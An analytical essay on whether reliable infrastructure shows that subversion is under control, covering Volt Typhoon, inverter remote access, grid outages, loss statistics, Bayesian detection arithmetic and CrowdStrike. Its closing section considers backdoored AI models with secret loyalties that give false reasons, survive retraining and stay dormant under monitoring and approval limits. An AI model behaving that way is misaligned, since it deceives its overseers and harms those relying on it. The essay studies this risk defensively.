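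Volt Typhoon used this network to exploit flaws still unknown to the manufacturers in programs that manage whole networks. Like SolarWinds' Orion, these programs let whoever controls them reach many other computers, but Volt Typhoon exploited existing flaws instead of altering the products.

Lumen notified hundreds of victims and warned that it had not seen all of the group's activity, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected. The group is therefore still active nearly three years after the FBI's operation. Nobody outside the group can say how many footholds it has in electricity companies, or how many of those give access to equipment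 that could cut off customers' power.

### Remote functions in imported inverters

An inverter converts the direct current from a solar panel or battery into the alternating current that the grid uses. Most inverters connect to the internet so that owners can monitor their output and manufacturers can send updates. Chinese companies make most of the world's inverters. Manufacturers can often change an inverter's settings remotely. This access is not a backdoor, because they tell customers about it, but a manufacturer acting under orders, or an intruder in its systems, could use it as one.

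The EU has more than 300 gigawatts of solar capacity, and Europe's grid operators hold 3 gigawatts in reserve, less than a hundredth of that. If a typical home system produces 10 kilowatts in full sun, switching off 300,000 such systems would use up the reserve. Someone who switched off several times that number at once could cause a blackout, and switching them on and off repeatedly might be worse.

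In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found communication devices in some Chinese inverters and batteries that the product documents did not list. Such a device could let somebody reach the equipment even behind its owner's firewall. The report relied on two unnamed people, and nobody has publicly produced the devices or shown what they were for. An undocumented radio might be an unused component of a standard circuit board. Better evidence that manufacturers can switch inverters off remotely came in November 2024, when inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States during a commercial dispute.

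Governments have responded by restricting either remote access to power equipment or the equipment itself. Lithuania has barred remote access from China to larger solar, wind and battery installations, but lets their owners keep the equipment. A Texas law also focuses on remote access, according to Morgan Lewis' *Bulk-power system executive order adds a new grid supply chain compliance layer* (2026). The US government is going further. On 26 August 2026 President Trump signed an order that allows the energy secretary to prohibit new foreign equipment that poses an undue risk to the main grid. White & Case's *President Trump orders potential restrictions on certain foreign electric power equipment* lists inverters, transformers and control systems among the products covered. The secretary must also identify risky equipment already in place and recommend whether to isolate, monitor or replace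 it, according to Steptoe's *Executive Order 14420 national emergency declaration imposes new restrictions*.

Blocking remote access costs much less than replacing working equipment, and it protects against both the manufacturer and an intruder at the manufacturer. It fails if the inverter contains a radio that nobody knows about, or if a planted function is triggered by a date alone. A ban deals with those cases, at least for the banned suppliers. But a rule based on the country of manufacture would not have helped in Poland, where the attackers used or damaged equipment from companies such as Fortinet, Hitachi, Siemens and Moxa, none of which is Chinese or Russian.

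### How reliable the supply is

The US Energy Information Administration calculated that the average American customer was without electricity for about 11 hours in 2024, nearly twice the average of the previous ten years. Hurricanes and other major events accounted for about 80% of this, leaving roughly two hours of ordinary interruptions. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reported an average of 11.7 minutes for the same year. This excludes planned work, interruptions of three minutes or less and exceptional events such as natural disasters, so it is fairer to compare it with the two hours of ordinary interruptions in the US. The average is over an hour in several southern and eastern European countries.

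The average American had power 99.87% of the time in a bad year, and the average German about 99.998%. These averages are calculated from interruptions, so an intruder who has not yet switched anything off does not affect them.

Weather caused 80% of the major outages that American utilities reported to the Department of Energy between 2000 and 2023, according to the research group Climate Central. Equipment failures, mistakes, shortages and attacks caused the rest. The department receives well over a hundred reports a year of vandalism, suspicious activity or physical attacks, but few of these incidents cut off anyone's power. A cyberattack in March 2019 briefly interrupted communications with wind and solar sites in the western United States, but the sites kept generating, as those in Poland did.

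| Main cause | Example | Cut off | Longest interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Hurricane Beryl, Texas, July 2024 | More than 2 million customers | Over a week |
| Human error | A technician's switching mistake, Arizona and California, September 2011 | 2.7 million customers | About 12 hours |
| Loss of voltage control | Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Nearly all of both mainlands | About 16 hours |
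| Physical attack | Arson on power cables, Berlin, January 2026 | About 45,000 households | Four days |
| Cyberattack | Ukraine, December 2015 | About 230,000 people | Six hours |
| Cyberattack | Poland, December 2025 | Nobody | None |

The arson in Berlin, five days after the attacks in Poland, did far more harm to customers than all of those attacks combined. Burnt cables take days to replace, while a crew can close a breaker as soon as it arrives. The comparison would change if an attacker destroyed large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace.

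### A blackout without an attacker

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity within seconds. Trains stopped and mobile networks failed. Portugal's grid was back shortly after midnight, and Spain's at about four in the morning.

Experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the collapse to rising voltage. Large conventional power stations normally do much of the work of holding voltage down, but few were running that day, and some of those did less than the rules required. As the voltage rose, solar farms and other plants disconnected to protect themselves. Some of these had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. Spain and Portugal soon lost far more generation than the reserves could replace, and their grid separated from the rest of Europe. Engineers restored the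 supply using hydroelectric stations that can start without outside power and the connections to France and Morocco.

The Spanish government blamed both the grid operator, for scheduling too few suitable power stations, and the power companies, whose plants had not controlled voltage properly. The operator and the companies have blamed each other. No single fault would have been enough to cause the blackout, and several plants disconnected earlier than they should have.

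Many people at first suspected an attack, and a Spanish judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage the next day. Seven weeks later, the government reported that its investigators had examined data from the grid operator and the power companies and found no sign of an attack, but had found weaknesses in the companies' computer security.

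## Does reliable infrastructure show that subversion is under control?

The average German had electricity for about 99.998% of 2024, and the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal the following year had no attacker behind it. Many people conclude from records like these that somebody must have the risk of subversion in hand. Written out in full, the argument is roughly this:

1. Vital services such as electricity, banking and hospitals depend on computers.
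2. Capable attackers have had decades in which to subvert those computers.
3. The services have stayed reliable, and losses from attacks have stayed within bounds.
4. If subversion were common and nobody were managing it, outages and losses would have revealed it.
5. Therefore the people who run these services are managing the risk.
6. Similar practices will manage the same risk in AI.

Few writers defend every step, but several have defended parts of it well.

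### The case for reassurance

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010), in *Providing Security With Insecure Systems*, pointed out that experts had been giving the same warnings about computer security for thirty years, and that none of the giant disasters they predicted had happened. He attributes this to the laws, contracts, phone calls and personal relationships that surround computers and catch much of what goes wrong. In the 1980s, for example, while engineers worried about secure digital signatures, businesses began accepting faxed signatures, which are easy to forge. This worked because a single forged fax can seldom do serious harm when a deal also involves meetings, calls and bank transfers that the forger would have to fake too. Criminals also make mistakes, and make more of them when they recruit helpers, for instance to launder money.

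Odlyzko went further in a 2019 essay, *Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important*. According to the long extracts in Fabius Maximus' blog post *Why hackers haven't destroyed America* (2019), Odlyzko observed that companies had neglected simple protective tools for decades without terrible consequences, and that most well-known computer disasters had come from ordinary bugs and operators' mistakes. He doubted that any of them had hurt a large population as badly as Hurricane Maria hurt Puerto Rico in 2017. He thinks a great digital disaster "almost surely will" come, but argues that preparing for it should compete for money with preparing for everything else that threatens a society.

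James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, looks instead at the attackers in *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020). He reserves the word "catastrophe" for events with large-scale casualties and destruction, and finds that no cyberattack had caused one despite 25 years of predictions. He argues that criminals mostly lack the skill and would earn little from it. Russia and China have the skill, but a catastrophic attack on the United States would bring retaliation just as severe, so they prefer spying and political pressure. Lewis adds that modern economies are harder to damage than they look. Planners before the Second World War expected bombing to break civilian morale and production, but resistance hardened and factories recovered. His statement that nobody had ever died from a cyberattack is out of date. In June 2025 King's College Hospital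 in London said that a long wait for a blood test, caused by an attack on its laboratory supplier, had contributed to a patient's death.

Tom Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* (2026) has the best figures on losses. Johansmeyer, a researcher at the University of Kent who used to work in insurance, lists 24 events since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and affected a significant number of victims. He leaves out large losses that fell on a single company.

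| Years | Events | Total loss (2025 dollars) | Costliest event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 14 | $293 billion | SoBig, a computer worm ($73 billion) |
| 2007–2008 | 3 | $39 billion | Storm Worm ($17.5 billion) |
| 2013 | 1 | $1 billion | CryptoLocker, which held files to ransom ($1 billion) |
| 2017 | 2 | $18 billion | NotPetya ($13 billion) |
| 2023–2024 | 4 | $5 billion | The CrowdStrike failure ($1.7 billion) |

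The 24 losses total about $356 billion, although a summary by category in the same article totals $378 billion. Natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone. Johansmeyer concludes that cyber catastrophes are costly but that economies can absorb them, and that they have become much smaller since 2007.

Johansmeyer's 93 estimates come from twenty sources, several of which are popular articles of the "ten worst viruses" kind, and he himself calls his figure for one event "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". About $203 billion of the total comes from four worms for which he either used an estimate by the security firm mi2g or chose a figure partly because it was close to mi2g's. Critics accused the firm of spreading fear. Johansmeyer replies that people who publish such estimates usually gain from alarm, so the true losses are probably smaller still. This supports his claim about the size of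 the losses better than his claim that they have declined since 2007, because if the early figures are too high, the fall is less steep than it looks.

Some of the recent figures may be too low. The $1.6 billion for the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare is the top of the range that its owner, UnitedHealth, forecast for its own costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the attack halted insurance claims and pharmacy processing across the United States for weeks, so pharmacies and doctors presumably lost money too. For the theft of data through MOVEit, a file-transfer product, Johansmeyer chose $1 billion, although published estimates went up to $15.8 billion. He explains in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* that the high estimates multiply the number of stolen records by a standard cost, which gives absurd results for some victims, and that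 insurers told him the loss was contained. He is probably right about the companies' costs, but those don't include the harm to the roughly 90 million people affected.

The claim that services stayed reliable therefore holds for whole countries over many years, but less well for particular places. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, a paper for people who operate heart-lung machines, reports that the WannaCry worm took out 50 British hospitals in 2017 and led to almost 20,000 cancelled appointments. WannaCry, at $5.2 billion, is only about halfway down Johansmeyer's list.

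### Good service with and without an intruder

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that outages and losses would have revealed unmanaged subversion. An intruder who only reads messages, or who keeps a foothold for later, causes neither. Juniper's firewalls worked normally for the three years in which they contained a constant inserted by an intruder. As far as anyone knows, NotPetya is the only one of the 24 events on Johansmeyer's list that began with a subverted product, and the list does not include the SolarWinds backdoor.

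Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes it possible to calculate how much a run of good service should reassure an operator:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose an electricity company thinks there is a 20% chance that an intruder has dormant access to its network. Without an intruder, the company has a 95% chance of getting through a year without a major outage, since storms and faults happen anyway. A patient intruder would use the access to cut the power in only one year out of a hundred, which lowers that chance to 95% × 99%, or about 94%. A year without a major outage therefore multiplies the odds of an intruder by 0.99, from 0.25 to 0.2475, and the probability falls from 20% to 19.8%.

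The table continues the example. A reckless intruder would cut the power in half of all years. The search has a 60% chance of finding an intruder if there is one, and it never raises a false alarm. All these numbers are invented.

| What the company observes | Chance that an intruder is present |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| One good year, if the intruder would be patient | 19.8% |
| Ten good years, if the intruder would be patient | 18.4% |
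| One good year, if the intruder would be reckless | 11% |
| Ten good years, if the intruder would be reckless | 0.02% |
| One search that finds nothing | 9% |

Reliable service is excellent evidence that a system has no intruders trying to disrupt it, but almost no evidence that it has no spies. One moderately good search for a patient intruder lowers the probability that one is present far more than ten years without an outage does.

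Odlyzko himself gave part of the reason in 2019, when Communications of the ACM asked him why operating systems had become so much more reliable even as they became so much more complex. He replied, among other things, that hostile programs often push a system into strange states that seldom occur in ordinary use. A trigger is a strange state that the attacker has chosen, so programmers can keep making a system more reliable without coming across its backdoor.

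The example does not show that an intruder is present. The company's estimate started at 20% because I chose that number, and it would have stayed near 1% if it had started there. People who believe that vital networks are full of undiscovered backdoors cannot cite the lack of disruption as evidence either. *Uncertainty in security* (2025), a published lecture, lists the impossibility of falsifying security claims among the causes of uncertainty in the field, and this applies to alarming claims as well as reassuring ones. The starting estimate has to come from other evidence, such as the discovery of Volt Typhoon in the networks of energy and water companies.

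### Attackers who hold back

Lewis attributes the absence of a catastrophe to attackers' fear of retaliation. Schneier (2018), in *What Happened to Cyber 9/11?*, attributes it to the small number of terrorists. He also quotes the security researcher Rob Graham, who thinks that anyone who wants a major blackout would do better to bomb power lines than to hack them. These explanations are plausible and have little to do with the quality of the defences, so the absence of a catastrophe does not by itself show that the defences work.

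Lewis could fairly answer that deterrence helps manage the risk of open attacks, since governments work to make their threats believable. But he also says that states are willing to be caught spying. If so, deterrence does little to stop them from planting backdoors like those Juniper and SolarWinds shipped to their customers. Deterrence may also stop working in a war. Lewis expects Iran, for example, to cause major damage to the United States by cyberattack only once it has decided on a major armed conflict. Dormant access that had done no harm for years would be most useful then.

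The war in Ukraine is some evidence on the other side. Since 2022 Russia has damaged the Ukrainian grid far more with missiles and drones than with software. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) cites research concluding that states seeking to inflict harm are more likely to choose physical weapons. That may well be the normal pattern between neighbours, but a state that wanted to hurt a distant, better-defended country would have fewer missiles that could reach it and might value a backdoor more.

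### Twenty-seven quiet years

Johansmeyer's list covers the 27 years from 1998 to 2024. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) mentions scenarios in which a cyber catastrophe costs more than 1% of the affected region's yearly output. It notes that no such catastrophe had yet happened and calls their frequency "deeply uncertain".

Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is the same every year, *p*, and that one year does not affect the next. The probability of 27 years without one is then (1 − *p*)²⁷, which is 5% if *p* is 10.5%. Statisticians conventionally reject a value of *p* only if it makes the observed result less than 5% likely, so the record rules out only yearly chances above about 10%. At 10% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next ten years would be about two in three.

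This is only an upper limit, and the true figure may be far smaller. If the yearly chance were 3%, the probability of 27 quiet years would be 44%, and if it were 1%, the probability would be 76%. The record is compatible with a yearly chance of either 1% or 10%, and a government would plan very differently for each. It would take about 300 quiet years to rule out a yearly chance of 1%.

Even the 10% figure holds only if conditions stay the same. If the chance is close to zero in peacetime and one in two during a war between major powers, 27 years without such a war can't be used to estimate the wartime chance. Attackers' tools also change, and so does how much depends on computers.

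Johansmeyer has a better argument about how bad a catastrophe would be. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which a cyberattack cuts power to 93 million Americans and costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. The 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people and cost less than $10 billion. He finds it hard to see why a blackout affecting twice as many people should cost more than 24 times as much. Part of the reason is that malware in the scenario damages generators, leaving some customers without power for weeks, whereas in 2003 power returned within days. Still, the comparison is a good reason to distrust the largest forecasts.

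### The backdoors nobody found

The earlier cases include only backdoors that somebody found, and we can learn little from the number found without knowing what share of all backdoors it represents. If people eventually find a share *r* of all backdoors, they miss (1 − *r*) ÷ *r* for each one they find. If they find one in ten, a rate assumed here to make the arithmetic easy, they miss about nine for each one they find. At one in two they would miss one, and at one in a hundred they would miss 99.

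Nobody knows what share of subversion is detected, and it must vary a great deal. Automatic scanners now catch crude password-stealing packages within minutes, but the backdoors in XZ Utils and SolarWinds were found only because someone investigated a small anomaly. Odlyzko would count this in favour of his view that attackers usually make mistakes and leave traces, for which he cites Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges and then escaped from the site. But these examples include only attacks that were discovered, so they can't show how often attackers leave no traces.

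An operator could measure the detection rate by having a trusted team plant harmless backdoors and counting how many the reviewers find, as Kokkonis and colleagues did to test their tool. Another method compares two independent searches of the same software. If one team finds ten backdoors and another finds eight, with two in common, the second team found a fifth of the first team's. Its eight are then probably about a fifth of the total, which would be 40. The teams have found 16 between them and missed about 24. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same easy cases, which is likely with backdoors. Results from either method would be much better evidence of whether operators are managing subversion than any figure for outages.

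### One update and 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally showed how far one supplier's update can reach. Its program Falcon watches computers for signs of attack, and CrowdStrike often sends it files of new detection rules. Part of Falcon runs in the operating system's kernel, where an error can stop the whole machine.

According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of one type of rule listed 21 values to check, but the program supplied only 20. The tests missed this because every earlier rule accepted anything in the 21st place, so the program never tried to read that value. A tool that checks new rules also expected 21 values, so it approved a file containing a rule that required the program to read the 21st. When the program tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed.

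CrowdStrike's faulty file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found disruptions at 759 American hospitals, affecting nearly 1,100 services. More than half of these services were either non-clinical or had a purpose the researchers could not identify.

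A bug caused the CrowdStrike outage, which provides evidence for both sides. In the defenders' favour, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were online again within ten days, and two firms estimated the cost at $1.7 billion and $5.4 billion. But someone who controlled CrowdStrike's release process could have reached the same computers with the same rights. Falcon's rule files contain data rather than program code, so an attacker would probably have had to tamper with updates to the program itself, which go to the same customers. The attacker would also have tried to avoid crashes. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes because computers were failing all over the world, while customers ran the SolarWinds backdoor for months.

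CrowdStrike now releases new rules in stages, starting with a few computers, and gives customers more control over when they receive them. This should catch most crashes, but it would not catch a backdoor that waits two weeks before doing anything.

### Shared dependence

The security engineer Dan Geer had warned of such a failure for about twenty years. In *A Rubicon* (2018) he argues that risk comes from dependence, and that dependence passes along a chain. A hospital may depend, through three suppliers, on a component its staff have never heard of. Spare equipment is the usual protection against breakdowns, but Geer points out that identical spares make things worse against a deliberate attacker. Two servers that each fail on 1% of days for unrelated reasons fail together on 0.01% of days, but if both contain the same backdoor, one command stops them both. Protection against an attacker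 requires a second way of doing the job that does not share the first one's weaknesses.

Shared dependence also makes a record without incidents less informative. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) discusses why insurers cannot treat losses from a cloud failure as independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a serious loss in any year. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer pays about ten claims a year and can soon estimate its risk well. If the losses instead come from one cloud provider that all the firms rely on, and that has a 1% chance of failing badly each year, the average is still ten claims a year, but they arrive a thousand at a time. The insurer then has a 76% chance of seeing no claims in 27 years.

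Geer adds that long gaps between disasters encourage people to assume they are safe and to depend on computers even more, which makes the next disaster bigger. He takes it as an axiom that total risk grows with total dependence. Johansmeyer's figures seem to contradict him, since dependence on computers has grown enormously since 2007 while recorded losses have fallen. Some of that fall must be real, because software companies have made it much harder to exploit the weaknesses that let mass worms spread in the early 2000s. But rare losses from a widely shared component would not yet appear in the figures, so the decline does not refute Geer.

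In *It Is Time to Act*, written a week after the CrowdStrike failure, Geer (2024) describes the highest goal of security engineering as "no silent failure". Systems will fail, but their operators should always know when they do. By this standard CrowdStrike's mistake was a fairly good failure and SolarWinds a very bad one, although only CrowdStrike's mistake interrupted service.

### Recovery as a form of management

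Defenders of the reliability argument can accept most of this and still reply that harm is what matters, and that operators are good at undoing it. Johansmeyer stresses in *Lights Out* that the damage from cyberattacks is often reversible. Of 873 incidents between 2005 and 2023 in a database kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he counts only eight in which attackers destroyed data or sabotaged equipment in the energy sector. Ukrainian crews restored power by hand within hours in 2015, and the smaller Polish heat plant reloaded its controllers from backups. In the 2019 interview, Odlyzko put recovery ahead of prevention. He recommended backups that are hard to corrupt, and said that engineers can formally verify small backup systems but not a whole operating system.

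On this view, a company that can restore its service in a day has managed the risk of an outage, even if it doesn't know about a backdoor in its network. This seems to be the strongest version of the argument, because good service is direct evidence that a company can recover.

 Storms and faults test that ability every week.

Recovery can undo only some kinds of harm. Fixing a compromised Juniper firewall does not make the messages a spy has already read secret again. Restoring from a backup works only if the backup is older than the intruder's changes, and SolarWinds customers could have had nine months of backups that contained the backdoor. After an ordinary power outage, a substation's breakers stay closed once a repair crew closes them, but an attacker who is still in the network can open them again.

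Working by hand is expensive too. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals forced onto emergency procedures by a successful attack spend an average of more than 24 days on them, at a cost of $10 million. People also lose the skill. Geer gives the example of airline pilots, who get worse at flying by hand as the autopilot does more of the flying. He argues that organisations must use their manual methods regularly if they want to rely on them, and adds that countries which went straight to digital systems have no older equipment to fall back on.

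### From software to AI

The last step of the argument assumes that what has worked for software will work for AI. The table compares software and AI on the points that matter most for subversion.

| | Conventional software | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading it | Reviewers can read the source code | Nobody can read the weights in the same way |
| Rebuilding it | Independent builders can often produce an identical file | Large training runs do not normally give the same weights twice |
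| Repairing it | Developers delete the malicious code and rebuild | Developers retrain, and may not know whether the backdoor has gone |
| Replacing it | Often takes months or years | Can take days if the user gives it instructions in ordinary language |
| Watching it work | Operators read logs and network traffic | Operators can read most of its inputs and answers |
| Length of record | Decades | About four years of wide use |

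If no subverted AI model has caused a catastrophe in four years, the same method rules out only a yearly chance above about 53%, a much weaker result than it gives for 27 years.

Odlyzko's explanation of why insecure computers have done so little harm also fits AI less well. He credits the people and institutions around the computer, and society's tendency to slow dangerous things down. He cites electronic voting, where officials keep a paper record so they can check the count later. But companies adopt AI agents largely because the agents are fast and need fewer people. If a council uses one model to write a tender, compare the bids and check the comparison, any loyalty the model has could affect all three steps, even though they look like separate safeguards. Unlike a corrupt official in one council, a subverted model could distort the contracts of every council that uses it.

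*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) analyses financial firms whose agents all rely on one company's model. The value of attacking that company grows with the number of firms, and beyond a certain number a rational attacker will choose it over the individual firms. Even then, most recorded incidents may be small crimes against individual firms, so the record is a poor guide to the larger danger. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and it does not show that any real model serves enough firms to pass this threshold.

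Geer wrote in 2018 that people should never trust a machine-learned algorithm unless they can usefully ask it why it made a decision. He thought this had to be possible before society depended on such algorithms, because going back afterwards would be costly, if it was possible at all. Today's models will answer the question, but a model with a secret loyalty could give a false reason. Schneier (2019), in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, accepted that Odlyzko was right about the past but worried that this would change once computers could act physically. A compromised vehicle can kill someone, and restoring a backup would not undo that harm as it might with a spreadsheet.

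Other differences favour AI. A company that uses a model over the internet can often switch to a competitor's after a few days of testing, while Britain gave its telephone operators more than seven years to remove Huawei from their 5G networks. Switching helps less if both developers collected the same poisoned web pages. Developers can also retrain a model, which works best when they know the trigger. Because a model mostly takes in and produces ordinary text, its owner can keep a complete record and have people or another model read it. Reading the record would expose an agent that ran a strange command, but would be less likely to expose a model whose individually defensible answers leaned slightly towards one supplier.

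Of the defences used for software, limiting what a system can do carries over best to AI models, because it does not require anyone to understand the weights. A payments agent that needs a person's approval for every new account can do little damage with a hidden trigger, just as the bank's telephone check would protect the payroll firm. The limit is hard to keep in place because approvals take time, and after a year without mistakes, a manager will reasonably ask why staff still check the agent. But a model with a dormant backdoor would also have made no mistakes that year.
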